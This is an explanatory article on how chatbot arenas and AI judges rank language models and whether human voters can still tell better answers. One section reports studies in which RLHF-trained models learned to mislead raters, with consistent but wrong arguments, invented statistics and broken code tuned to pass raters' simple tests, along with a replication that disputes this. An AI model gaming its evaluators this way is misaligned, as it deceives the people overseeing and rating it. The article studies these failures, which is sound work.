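# Can human voters in chatbot arenas still judge frontier models, and how do they compare with AI judges?

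## How arenas and AI judges rank models, and what it means for a rater to reach a ceiling

A large language model is a computer program, trained on vast amounts of text, that writes an answer to whatever a person types (the prompt). For exam questions, a script can score a model's answers against an answer key. Most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a cover letter, a bedtime story or advice about a lease, has no answer key. The usual method for these requests is to have someone read two answers to the same prompt and pick one. A statistical model then turns many such picks into a ranking.

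The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena, a public website that researchers at UC Berkeley opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, then became a company, and has been called Arena since January 2026. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced the site with nine models and 4,700 votes from its first week. Arena now reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes. In 2023 an ordinary visitor could often spot a model's mistakes. Models have improved a great deal since, and it is no longer obvious that a visitor, or an AI model voting in the visitor's place, can tell which of two answers is better.

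### From prompt to vote

A battle starts when a visitor types a prompt. Arena draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. A decisive vote is one for A or B. The models' names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast after the names are visible does not count.

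Visitors choose the prompt, but LMArena chooses the two models that answer it. Under its leaderboard policy, models with higher scores and models with less certain scores are more likely to appear. A reweighting step in the later calculation keeps this uneven selection from biasing the result.

Voters get very little instruction. In *How It Works*, Arena asks them to decide which answer "best fits your needs", not which one is correct. The founders deliberately left out a grading rubric because they thought it too difficult to hold so many people to one standard, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Nobody pays the voters or requires them to look anything up, so a model loses votes for a factual error only if voters notice it and care.

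### From votes to scores

The site first ranked models with Elo, the chess system, which updates a player's rating after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that then ran the site, gave the reason for dropping it. A chess player improves or declines, but a released model mostly stays as it is, so the order in which votes arrive should not matter. The replacement was the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model one fixed number, its Arena score. The probability that A beats B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

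P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Here the gap is A's score minus B's. Software searches for the scores under which the actual votes would have been most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The constants are conventions. The site's code, reproduced in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), uses base 10, a scale of 400 and a starting rating of 1000, and Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic". Adding 50 points to every model would change no prediction, so a score describes a model's standing only relative to its rivals.

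For a gap of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25 and ten to that power is 0.562, so the higher-rated model's expected win rate is 1 divided by 1.562, or 64%. With smaller gaps, the higher-rated model has a much smaller advantage than the leaderboard positions suggest.

| Gap in points | Expected share of wins for the higher-rated model | Direct battles needed to rule out an even match |
|---|---|---|
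| 5 | 50.7% | about 18,600 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

The last column roughly estimates how many head-to-head votes it takes for the 95% margin of error to shrink to the gap between the win rate and 50%. Arena also uses each model's battles against other models to compare a pair, so the number of votes it actually needs differs. A 5-point lead can put a model in first place, though it means winning only about 507 of every 1,000 battles against the second-place model. Since November 2025, Arena has published a rank spread beside each model's position, which shows the best and worst rank that the uncertainty in the scores allows. It treats two models as tied when their spreads overlap.

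### Replacing the voter with an AI judge

Votes are slow to collect, and hiring people to judge answers is expensive. An AI-judged leaderboard uses a language model, called the AI judge, instead. The leaderboard's makers choose a fixed list of prompts, have every ranked model answer them, and instruct the judge, which is a separate model, to pick the better answer in each pair.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) worked out much of the procedure in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that the order of the answers affected the verdict. When they swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 returned the same verdict only 65% of the time, and the other two judges they tried did worse. They therefore ran every comparison in both orders and recorded a win only when the same answer won both times.

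Arena-Hard-Auto, from 2024, uses GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 500 hard prompts from Arena's own traffic with fixed baseline answers from a different version of GPT-4, according to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). *JudgeBench* (2024) reports that the judge is instructed to write its own answer before comparing the other two. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the leaderboard, reports that each evaluation costs $20 and that agreement with Arena's rankings is 98.6%.

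Developers compare AI judges with Arena because open-ended prompts have no answer key, so they cannot count a judge's mistakes. They need some other set of judgments to treat as correct, called an anchor, and human preference was the natural choice because they were trying to predict it. *Replacing Judges with Juries* treats Arena's votes as ground truth, and AutoEval, Arena's own 2026 system, still uses human votes to calibrate an automated rater.

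Checking an AI judge by its agreement with the crowd has two problems. Agreement on the order of models is much easier to reach than agreement on single answers, because individual errors cancel out over hundreds of prompts. More seriously, a judge and a crowd that share a weakness will agree because of it. If both favor longer answers, their agreement rises whether or not those answers are better.

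### The agreement studies of 2023 and 2024

Two papers gave the first evidence that these ratings can be trusted, and work on AI judges such as *FairJudge* (2026) still credits those papers with establishing the method.

In the 2023 study, Zheng, Chiang and their co-authors wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories ranging from role-play to coding. Six models answered them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B (a base model with no training in conversation). GPT-4 judged the answers, as did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters would give the same verdict on the same question. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ties included,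 the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

The same team then had GPT-4 judge 3,066 battles from Arena. In 1,944 of them, both the voter and GPT-4 gave a decisive verdict, and they agreed on 87% of these. In the rest, the voter or GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order of the answers was swapped. Agreement across all the battles was 64%.

Two other results from Zheng and colleagues matter more today than the headline 85% agreement between GPT-4 and humans. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, so a good part of the 85% came from easy contests. The researchers also showed GPT-4's judgments to people who had disagreed with them. These people called the judgments reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4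 can help people judge better. That may be right, but GPT-4 could also have produced these numbers by persuading people without improving their judgment.

Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge 320 battles that visitors had already voted on, 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B and 160 between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, Berkeley graduate students, did not know which model had written which answer. They checked the answers against search engines and other sources, spending three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with individual experts in 72.8% to 83.1% of battles, while the experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of the Llama battles and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Chiang and colleagues attribute the voters' lower agreement mostly to mistakes and overlooked factual errors. The gap is less clear in the GPT-3.5 battles, where one expert agreed with the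 voters more often (83.1%) than with the other expert (79.4%).

Overlooked errors may also shrink the gaps between models on a leaderboard. In the same data, voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the wins against Llama-2-13B, while the two experts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those win rates correspond to a lead of roughly 254 points for the voters and 370 and 329 points for the experts. Careless votes pull any contest towards an even split, which may explain why the voters favoured the right model but understated its lead.

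All of this evidence concerns models whose differences a graduate student could find in five minutes. An agreement rate measured on Llama-2-13B does not apply to the leaders of Arena's October 2026 agent ranking, which include GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

### Can a person recognise an answer better than their own?

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, thinks that people cannot judge which model is stronger beyond a certain point. He argues that you can recognize someone less able than you because they lose the thread or contradict themselves, but someone more able may just confuse you, as nonsense would. He says anyone could see that GPT-4 was stronger than GPT-3.5, but people lack such signs for comparing models above GPT-4. When he tested this with a question about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British India, he got two long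 answers that broadly agreed but stressed different motives, and he could not say which was better.

The argument is stronger than the Cornwallis example, because the two answers may have been equally good and his vote of "tie" correct. To show that someone missed a difference, we first have to know that there was one. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, Goedecke adds a better example from his own work. GPT-5 was poorly received at launch, and he needed about three months of use to conclude that it was very strong at long programming tasks. He eventually recognised its quality by seeing what it got done, whereas a voter on Arena sees two answers and usually moves on.

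Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it, which counts against Goedecke's view. One of the 80 questions in the 2023 study asks for an x that makes 4x³ − 9x − 14 equal zero. If one model answers 2 and the other answers 3, a voter who can't solve a cubic equation can still substitute both numbers and see that 32 − 18 − 14 is 0, while 108 − 27 − 14 is 67. Similarly, a voter can run code to see whether it crashes. Judging a battle is also easier than marking a single answer, because the voter can see where the two answers disagree and check there. Voters also write their own prompts. LMArena says its voters include subject-matter experts, who may know exactly what a good answer to their question has to contain.

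How far this helps depends on the prompt, because the cubic has a quick test and the Cornwallis question doesn't. Even when a test exists, the rater has to carry it out. In the 2023 study, the AI judge, GPT-4, graded answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, and accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the wrong answer misled it. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve each problem first and included its solution in the judging prompt, failures fell to 3 in 20. Voters in a hurry could have the same trouble, although nobody tested them for it.

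### Separation, validity and the ceiling

The dispute is easier to settle when it is split into three questions that can be tested with votes: whether votes still separate the models, whether voters pick the correct answer, and what voters go by when they don't. The first question is about separation, which a leaderboard shows directly. The second is about validity, meaning whether votes track the quality they are supposed to measure. A leaderboard can't show validity because a vote for the right answer looks the same in the data as a vote for the wrong one.

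Suppose two models, Long and Short, meet in 1,000 battles, each on a problem where exactly one of them is right. Each is right 500 times. Long writes the longer answer in 900 battles, whether or not it is right, and every voter picks the longer answer. Long then wins 900 battles to 100, which the formula converts into a lead of 382 points. The statistical uncertainty is small, since 1,000 votes put the lead somewhere between about 350 and 420. But voters picked the correct answer in only 500 of the 1,000 battles, no better than chance. If Short were right every time, the votes and Long's lead would be the same, and voters would be right only in the 100 battles where Short wrote more. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of the lead more precise, but the lead still wouldn't show which model is right more often.

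In the 2023 study, researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding any information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original, so that a list of five became a list of ten. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. If the 23 cases had been Arena battles, a 21-win record would have been worth about 408 points from padding alone. Human voters have the same weakness, so Arena introduced style control, which estimates how much length and formatting contribute to votes and removes that part from the scores.

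A rater has reached a ceiling when prompts are so difficult that the rater's choice no longer depends on which answer is better. One possible test would take two answers of the same length, layout and tone, one right and one wrong, and swap their conclusions. If the votes changed, the rater could still judge quality to some extent. Otherwise, the prompt would be above the rater's ceiling, however confident the rater was. A rater's ceiling also depends on the kind of task. A nurse, for example, may judge answers about drug doses well but judge answers about contract law by their headings.

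Weak separation between two models does not prove that voters have reached a ceiling, because models that both solve every problem will split the votes evenly however expert the voters are. AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), the write-up of a talk by Arena's Peter Gostev, says that preference has no fixed ceiling, because people can go on preferring one answer to another even after models have solved every question on a benchmark. That is true of the scale, but voters may still reach a ceiling in their ability to judge the answers they are comparing. Gostev also reports that in battles between the top 25 models, the share of "both are bad" votes fell from 17–20% before reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to about 9% in the latest period. The decline could be due to better answers or to voters no longer catching errors.

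## Votes on mathematics prompts that have a correct answer

Many mathematics prompts have a correct answer, so votes on them can help show whether voters still catch errors. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a large set of public Arena votes, had AI models work out which answers to the mathematics problems were right, and checked how often people had voted for them.

LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 votes that visitors cast between 17 April and 25 July 2025. Each row contains a conversation, the names of the two models, the vote, and tags such as "math" that a language model assigned. One popular test question, how many r's are in "strawberry", appears 205 times.

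Jung and colleagues count 135,634 votes on 53 models. Model A won 35.8% of the battles, Model B won 36.7%, and the other 27.5% ended in a tie or "both are bad".

### Building the answer key

The data contain 8,035 prompts with the mathematics tag, but many have no single right answer, as with a request to explain what a derivative is. Jung and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the questions with a well-defined, verifiable answer, which left 2,773 prompts, or about 2% of all votes.

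To find out which answers were right, they then gave each prompt and both models' answers to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked each to mark every answer correct or incorrect and give a reason. They kept only the 2,143 cases in which the two graders agreed.

Both answers were right in 67% of these battles, just one was right in 23%, and both were wrong in about 10%. Only the battles with one right answer, roughly 490 of them, can test whether voters recognise a correct answer, and voters chose it 74% of the time.

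Guessing would have produced 50%. With about 490 battles, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so these voters were clearly responding to correctness or something correlated with it. They had not reached the limit of their ability to judge on these problems, but they still failed to pick the right answer in about a quarter of the battles that had one.

Jung and colleagues found that the cases voters got wrong included complex formulas and calculations that require precision, such as discount rates, taxes and square roots. They don't report how many there were of each kind. Most of their examples are easy to check. Suppose a visitor asks for the price of a $250 coat with 20% off and 8% sales tax added afterwards. One model answers $216. The other subtracts 8 from 20, takes 12% off and answers $220. Both answers look reasonable, but anyone could check them with a calculator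 in ten seconds. A voter who picks $220 probably didn't do so. Mistakes like this reflect how much effort voters make, and they would occur even if the models were no better at arithmetic than the voters.

### Whether ties count in the 74%

The paper does not make clear whether ties were counted in the battles with one right answer. Jung and colleagues say they exclude ties when they rank models within a category and when they compare answers to political questions. For mathematics, they write only that people "selected the correct answer as the winner" 74% of the time, which could be a share of all battles or only of those that did not end in a tie.

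If the 74% figure excludes ties, voters who named a winner picked the wrong answer 26% of the time. If it includes ties, the remaining 26% combines ties and wrong choices, and voters who named a winner were right more than 74% of the time. For example, if 15% of these battles were ties, 11% of all votes would have gone to the wrong answer, and 87% of the decisive votes would have gone to the right one. Voters who named a winner were therefore right at least 74% of the time, and the true figure could be a good deal higher. The raw votes are public, so someone could work it out.

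### What decides the vote when both answers are right

When both answers were right, voters picked a winner 56% of the time, which produced about 800 decisive votes. Battles where only one answer was right produced at most 490. So even with mid-2025 models, voters could not have based most of their decisive votes on these problems on correctness.

The other 44% of battles with two right answers ended without a winner, compared with 27.5% in the data as a whole. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found a similar pattern in earlier Arena votes. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity, and a draw was 1.35 times as likely on the most objective prompts and 1.37 times as likely on the easiest. The gap between the two models in the rankings made almost no difference. A tie on a mathematics problem may therefore mean only that both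 models found the one correct answer.

Greetings are a strange exception. More than 1,000 prompts in the 2025 data consist only of "hi there" or something similar. These prompts are about as easy as possible, yet voters named a winner in 79% of the battles, more often than in the data as a whole. Jung and colleagues think the choices were arbitrary and add noise to the rankings. They may be right, though voters could also sincerely prefer the friendlier of two greetings. Arbitrary votes would bring models' leaderboard scores closer together, whereas a shared taste for a certain kind of greeting would move them further apart. Checking whether the same models keep winning would show which explanation is right, but Jung and colleagues do not report this for greetings.

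GPT-5.2 read samples of the mathematics answers and proposed six traits that voters might be going by: conciseness, elaboration, rich structure (steps, headings or tables), step-by-step derivation, careful handling of assumptions, and engagement with the user. It then compared the two answers in each battle and noted which showed each trait. In battles where both answers were right, 50% of the winning answers were concise, 48% were elaborate and 39% had rich structure.

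These percentages don't show what wins votes. Conciseness and elaboration are close to opposites, and they were about equally common among winners, but GPT-5.2 also found them about equally often across all the answers it tagged (2,256 and 2,259 times). The paper doesn't report how often losing answers were concise, so we can't tell whether conciseness helps. Some voters may strongly prefer only the result and others an explanation, in which case the average wouldn't show either preference.

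Jung and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence, the overlap between the two answers' traits. They measure it with Jaccard similarity, the number of traits both answers have divided by the number at least one has. If one answer is concise and structured and the other is concise and has a derivation, they share one of three traits, so the similarity is 0.33. In battles where both answers were right and voters still chose a winner, the average was 0.3, compared with 0.5 for answers paired at random. The researchers take the lower overlap as a sign that one answer stood out in style and won because of it.

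Part of that gap probably comes from the method alone. GPT-5.2 saw the two answers side by side and had to choose which was more concise, more elaborate and so on, which encourages it to find differences. Answers paired at random were never compared with each other this way. A fairer baseline would be the battles where both answers were right and the voter called a tie. If those pairs had a similarity well above 0.3, the style explanation would be much more convincing.

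### How large a lead correctness can produce

The figures from this study can be used to estimate how far apart a difference in correctness can place two models on a leaderboard. Jung and colleagues do not make this estimate, so the calculation that follows is an illustration based on their figures.

Call the two models' accuracies a1 and a2, and let q be the chance that a voter chooses the correct answer when only one is correct. Let b be the share of prompts that both models get right. Model 1 alone is then right on a1 − b of the prompts, and model 2 alone on a2 − b. Voters give model 1 a share q of the first group and a share 1 − q of the second, and model 2 receives the rest. Subtracting model 2's votes from model 1's gives

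margin = q(a1 − b) + (1 − q)(a2 − b) − (1 − q)(a1 − b) − q(a2 − b) = (2q − 1)(a1 − a2)

The term b cancels, so it doesn't matter whether the two models tend to fail on the same problems. The factor 2q − 1 is 0 when voters guess and 1 when they are always right. At q = 0.74 it is 0.48, the same as if 48% of voters knew the right answer and the rest tossed a coin.

If one model has 95% accuracy and another has 90%, the second makes twice as many errors, a difference many users would care about. Correctness gives the better model a margin of 0.48 × 5, or 2.4 percentage points, which is 24 more votes than its rival in 1,000 battles. If voters never made a mistake, the margin would still be only 50 votes.

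Suppose that voters also prefer one model's presentation, by 60 to 40 when both answers are right. If the models' errors are independent, both are right on 85.5% of the prompts. If voters name a winner in 56% of those battles, as they did in the 2025 data, the margin from presentation is 0.855 × 0.56 × 20, or 9.6 points, which is four times the margin from correctness. If the less accurate model has the more popular style, it finishes 7.2 points ahead, which corresponds to a lead of about 25 points in Arena score. A preference of 52.5 to 47.5 would cancel the more accurate model's advantage.

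If ties made up 15% of the battles with one right answer, the 2.4 points would become 2.0 or 3.2, depending on which reading of the 74% is correct. Presentation would still count for at least three times as much.

The balance depends heavily on how accurate the models are. From each row of the table below to the next, both models' errors halve, while the voters' skill and their preference for one model's presentation stay the same.

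| Accuracy of the two models | Battles with exactly one right answer | Margin from correctness | Margin from a 60:40 taste when both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 44% | 9.6 points | 5.4 points |
| 90% and 80% | 26% | 4.8 points | 8.1 points |
| 95% and 90% | 14% | 2.4 points | 9.6 points |
| 97.5% and 95% | 7% | 1.2 points | 10.4 points |

Correctness matters more than presentation in the first row and much less than presentation in the last, although voters are equally good at recognising a right answer in every row. As models improve, voters get fewer chances to reward one model over the other for being right, so presentation decides a larger share of the votes. An increase in votes for style is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that people have become worse judges or that the models have become too good for them to judge.

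The calculation keeps q fixed, which probably makes voters look better than they are. Good models are likely to fail mostly on harder problems, where errors are also harder to spot, so q should fall as accuracy rises. But if visitors give stronger models harder problems, accuracy on the prompts they submit may not rise much, and the balance could stay closer to the upper rows. On LMArena, the shares of hard prompts and coding prompts grew over the period up to July 2025, while the share of mathematics prompts fell.

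The formula also simplifies by using the same q whichever model is right, but voters who like a model's presentation will presumably forgive some of its errors too. Suppose they recognise the correct answer 69% of the time when it comes from the 95% model and 79% of the time when it comes from the 90% model, which has the nicer style. With independent errors, the 95% model's margin in the battles with one right answer drops from 2.4 points to 1.0.

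### Two models that did unusually well in some categories

In the real data, MiniMax-M1's mathematics results seem to reflect both correctness and presentation. The model was 19th in Jung and colleagues' overall ranking but first in mathematics, where it won 138 decisive battles and lost 30. Its highest win rates were 95% in algebra and 92% in advanced number theory. It ranked fourth by accuracy, and the researchers describe its answers as concise, clearly structured and complete with derivations.

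A record of 138 to 30 is a win rate of 82%. If decisive votes go to the correct answer 74% of the time, correctness alone could not give a model a win rate above 74%, even if its opponents were always wrong. With q at 87%, as in the earlier example with ties, MiniMax-M1 would need an accuracy lead of about 87 percentage points over its average opponent, which is hard to believe of a model in fourth place. Its voters may have been better than average at spotting algebra errors, and some of the 168 battles used prompts without a definite answer, but presentation very likely contributed to the record.

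Results for Anthropic's Claude models offer some evidence that voters reward correctness. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis, the category whose ranking differed most from the overall one. When Jung and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to explain these wins, its explanations repeatedly cited correctness and precision with structured data. This is suggestive at best, because the prompt told GPT-4o mini which answer had won, and a language model can always produce reasons for a given result. But if the explanation is right, voters reward accuracy when a task makes errors easy to see, and such tasks are too rare in the data to change the overall ranking much.

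### How far to trust the answer key

The paper reports no human check of the marks that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave to the mathematics answers. For the political questions, the researchers had three people label 278 answers and compared their labels with the AI labels. The mathematics key depends on the two models agreeing, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments can be wrong.

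The graders disagreed on 630 of the 2,773 problems, or 23%, which gives some cause for concern. Two graders who disagree about a problem with a definite answer can't both be right, so unless many of these prompts were ambiguous, at least one grader made a mistake in nearly every one of the 630 cases. Dropping these problems removes those mistakes but leaves any cases in which both graders made the same mistake.

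Such shared mistakes may be common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three later models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on pairs of answers with a trusted label. Each model chose the better answer in 91–93% of the pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their errors were about as closely correlated as those of three Gemini models, so using models from different companies hardly helped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* had already reported in 2025 that more accurate models make more similar errors. These tests covered different tasks and models, so the 7.7 figure doesn't apply to mathematics grading, but agreement between two strong graders is clearly weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

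It is hard to say whether errors in the answer key would raise or lower the 74%. If a fifth of the battles with "one right answer" really had two, because both graders wrongly rejected one of them, voters would split about evenly on those battles. They would have to be right on 80% of the rest to reach 74% overall, so 74% would understate their accuracy. But a wrong answer with a fluent derivation might fool both the graders and the voters, and the voters' mistake would then count as a success. Having mathematicians mark a few hundred problems would settle this and would not be expensive.

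The problems were fairly easy, which limits the result more than the answer key does. The 53 models ranged from small open ones to the leaders of mid-2025, and about 78% of their graded answers were correct. The typical failures involved taxes and discounts. The 630 problems that Jung and colleagues dropped were probably harder than the ones they kept. A voter who finds the right answer 74% of the time on this material might do much worse when comparing two proofs in number theory, which the study did not measure.

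### When presentation is a good reason to vote

Voters can sensibly prefer different answers even when both are correct, so not every such vote is noise or bias. A student who wants to learn how to solve an equation needs to see the steps, while someone checking a bill just wants the number. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, notes that even Arena's style control could not determine whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality.

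*JudgeProfile* (2026) reproduces a battle from the same 2025 data in which the visitor typed "Whats 1 + 1.. 11 right?" A small Gemma model played along with the joke but mentioned that the sum is 2 in standard mathematics. Amazon's Nova Pro replied that the answer is 2, not 11, and explained the difference between adding digits and placing them side by side. The visitor voted for Nova Pro. Of seven other people who later judged the same two answers, four preferred Gemma's, one preferred Nova Pro's and two chose neither. Twenty-one language models also judged the answers and split 10 to 11.

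Both answers get the arithmetic right, and only the visitor knew whether the question was a joke. Arena asks voters which answer best fits their needs, so a vote for either answer would have been valid. But neither vote would show which model is better at mathematics, and a developer who reads the mathematics ranking as a ranking of accuracy will be counting many votes like this one.

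## Experiments on people judging answers they cannot easily check

For the mathematics votes, visitors typed in their own problems, and AI models made the answer key afterwards. In an experiment, researchers can choose the questions, establish which answers are wrong and then see which of those people accept. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2023 and 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. Their exact percentages are out of date, but people still read in much the same way.

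### Errors that raters let through

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, deliberately put errors into answers to 40 general questions that need no special knowledge. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer and revised the results by hand. Some versions were correct, some contained about three major factual errors, and some had the grammar of an intermediate learner of English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. The major errors were blatant. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

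On Amazon's crowd-work site, 377 people compared these answers in pairs. Twenty "experts", who all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 pairs, and GPT-4 served as an AI judge. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings on the scale Arena uses.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
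| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Bad grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 |

The crowd rated the long answers full of errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which corresponds to winning 58% of the time. The experts' ratings correspond to the long answers winning only 31% of the time, but these ratings are imprecise because each is based on roughly 33 comparisons. Like the experts, GPT-4 preferred the short correct answers to the false ones, but it rated answers with bad grammar below answers with major factual errors.

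Anyone can reject Floga, so the crowd's problem here was too little attention rather than too little ability. Even when Wu and Aji had raters score accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, the crowd gave short answers with major errors almost the same accuracy scores as short correct ones.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told their raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. They also gave the models hidden instructions to write in a particular tone, such as authoritative or cautious, and marked the errors in a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowd reported factual errors most often in the cautious answers, where the researchers found them least often. Among the authoritative answers, the researchers found errors in 24.6% and the crowd in 2.2%. With no instruction about tone, the figures were 20.3% and 4.3%, and for cautious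 answers they were 12.5% and 7.1%.

The sample contains only about 60 answers for each tone, so the true error rates could be several points higher or lower. That cannot explain why the crowd missed nine in ten of the errors in authoritative answers. A better explanation is that raters spent little time on each pair, judging by their pay. They received 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and their median earnings were above £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. Few people can look up every claim in two answers in that time.

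Raters' general impression of an answer also affects how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters answers that the model had written for a different prompt. Raters rightly called these answers irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the swap had not changed the facts in them.

### Training a model on people's approval

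Developers use human judgments to train models as well as to rank them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The first model then answers many more prompts, and an algorithm adjusts it to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve of some wrong answers, this training may make such answers more common.

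Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for competition-style coding problems. The researchers checked the choices against answers from several people who had no time limit, and ran an average of 34 tests per problem on the programs.

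Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages. They had three minutes for each answer and earned $3 if they judged it correctly and $1.50 otherwise. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had written each answer before or after RLHF.

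| Task and what training rewarded | Approval | Wrong judgments | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: a reward model trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages: a reward model trained on people's earlier judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs: passing the two easiest checks | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

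The models' accuracy barely changed, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. For programs, approval and wrong judgments rose by almost the same amount, as we would expect if people had simply begun to accept more broken code. On the passages, one version of training left people wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

Less effort does not explain the decline. People used the full three minutes on the passages whether they were judging the model before or after its training, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the passages were nearly 4,000 words long, which takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so people with only three minutes had to rely heavily on the argument they were supposed to be checking.

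### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The software cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In their rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

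They then repeated the training that used Arena votes, this time with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy was close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving both models the information they needed.

This is a strong objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues still consider the risk plausible, but think the original study greatly exaggerated it. They did not repeat the part with human raters, so we don't know whether people would have caught the 28% of answers that the better model got wrong.

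The objection does less to weaken what Wen and colleagues found about people. The raters had the passage and still approved 70% of the wrong answers from the model trained on Arena votes, regardless of how the model came to write them. A reward model that cannot see the source is also a more realistic stand-in for an arena voter than it first seems, because a voter who asks about tenancy law, for example, often has no text that would settle the question.

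### Why raters go by the surface

A rater can see within seconds that an answer is fluent and gives reasons, but needs much longer to find out whether the reasons are true. Before chatbots, these cues were fairly reliable, because a person who could write a detailed, consistent explanation of a medical condition usually knew something about it. A rater who uses them saves a lot of time but makes some mistakes. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people judging chatbot answers still relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

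Raters can become less accurate when training rewards the cue they rely on. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and a rater approves every answer that looks well argued. At first, 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones look well argued, so the rater judges 81% of answers correctly without checking anything. Training on approval then raises those shares to 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Approval climbs from 75% to about 90%, and the rater's accuracy falls to about 73%, although neither the rater's habits nor the model's accuracy has changed.

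These numbers are invented, but the programming experiment followed the same steps. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues noticed that people checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers trained the model by rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests. Before training, its broken programs typically failed the first test that a student wrote. After training, they could pass all three to five of the student's tests, which the model had never seen. They were also more tangled, which made them harder to check by reading.

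On the passages, the untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and people noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One rater approved a wrong answer because of supporting statistics that the model had made up. Raters could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones by looking for consistency and evidence, though both are sensible things to look for.

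People may not notice when a cue unrelated to the reasoning sways their judgment. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), people judged the reasoning in comments with different labels for who wrote them. The labels influenced people more than they influenced language models, and people were about equally confident whether or not a comment contained a fallacy. Arena removes at least this cue by hiding the models' names.

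### How voting on an arena differs

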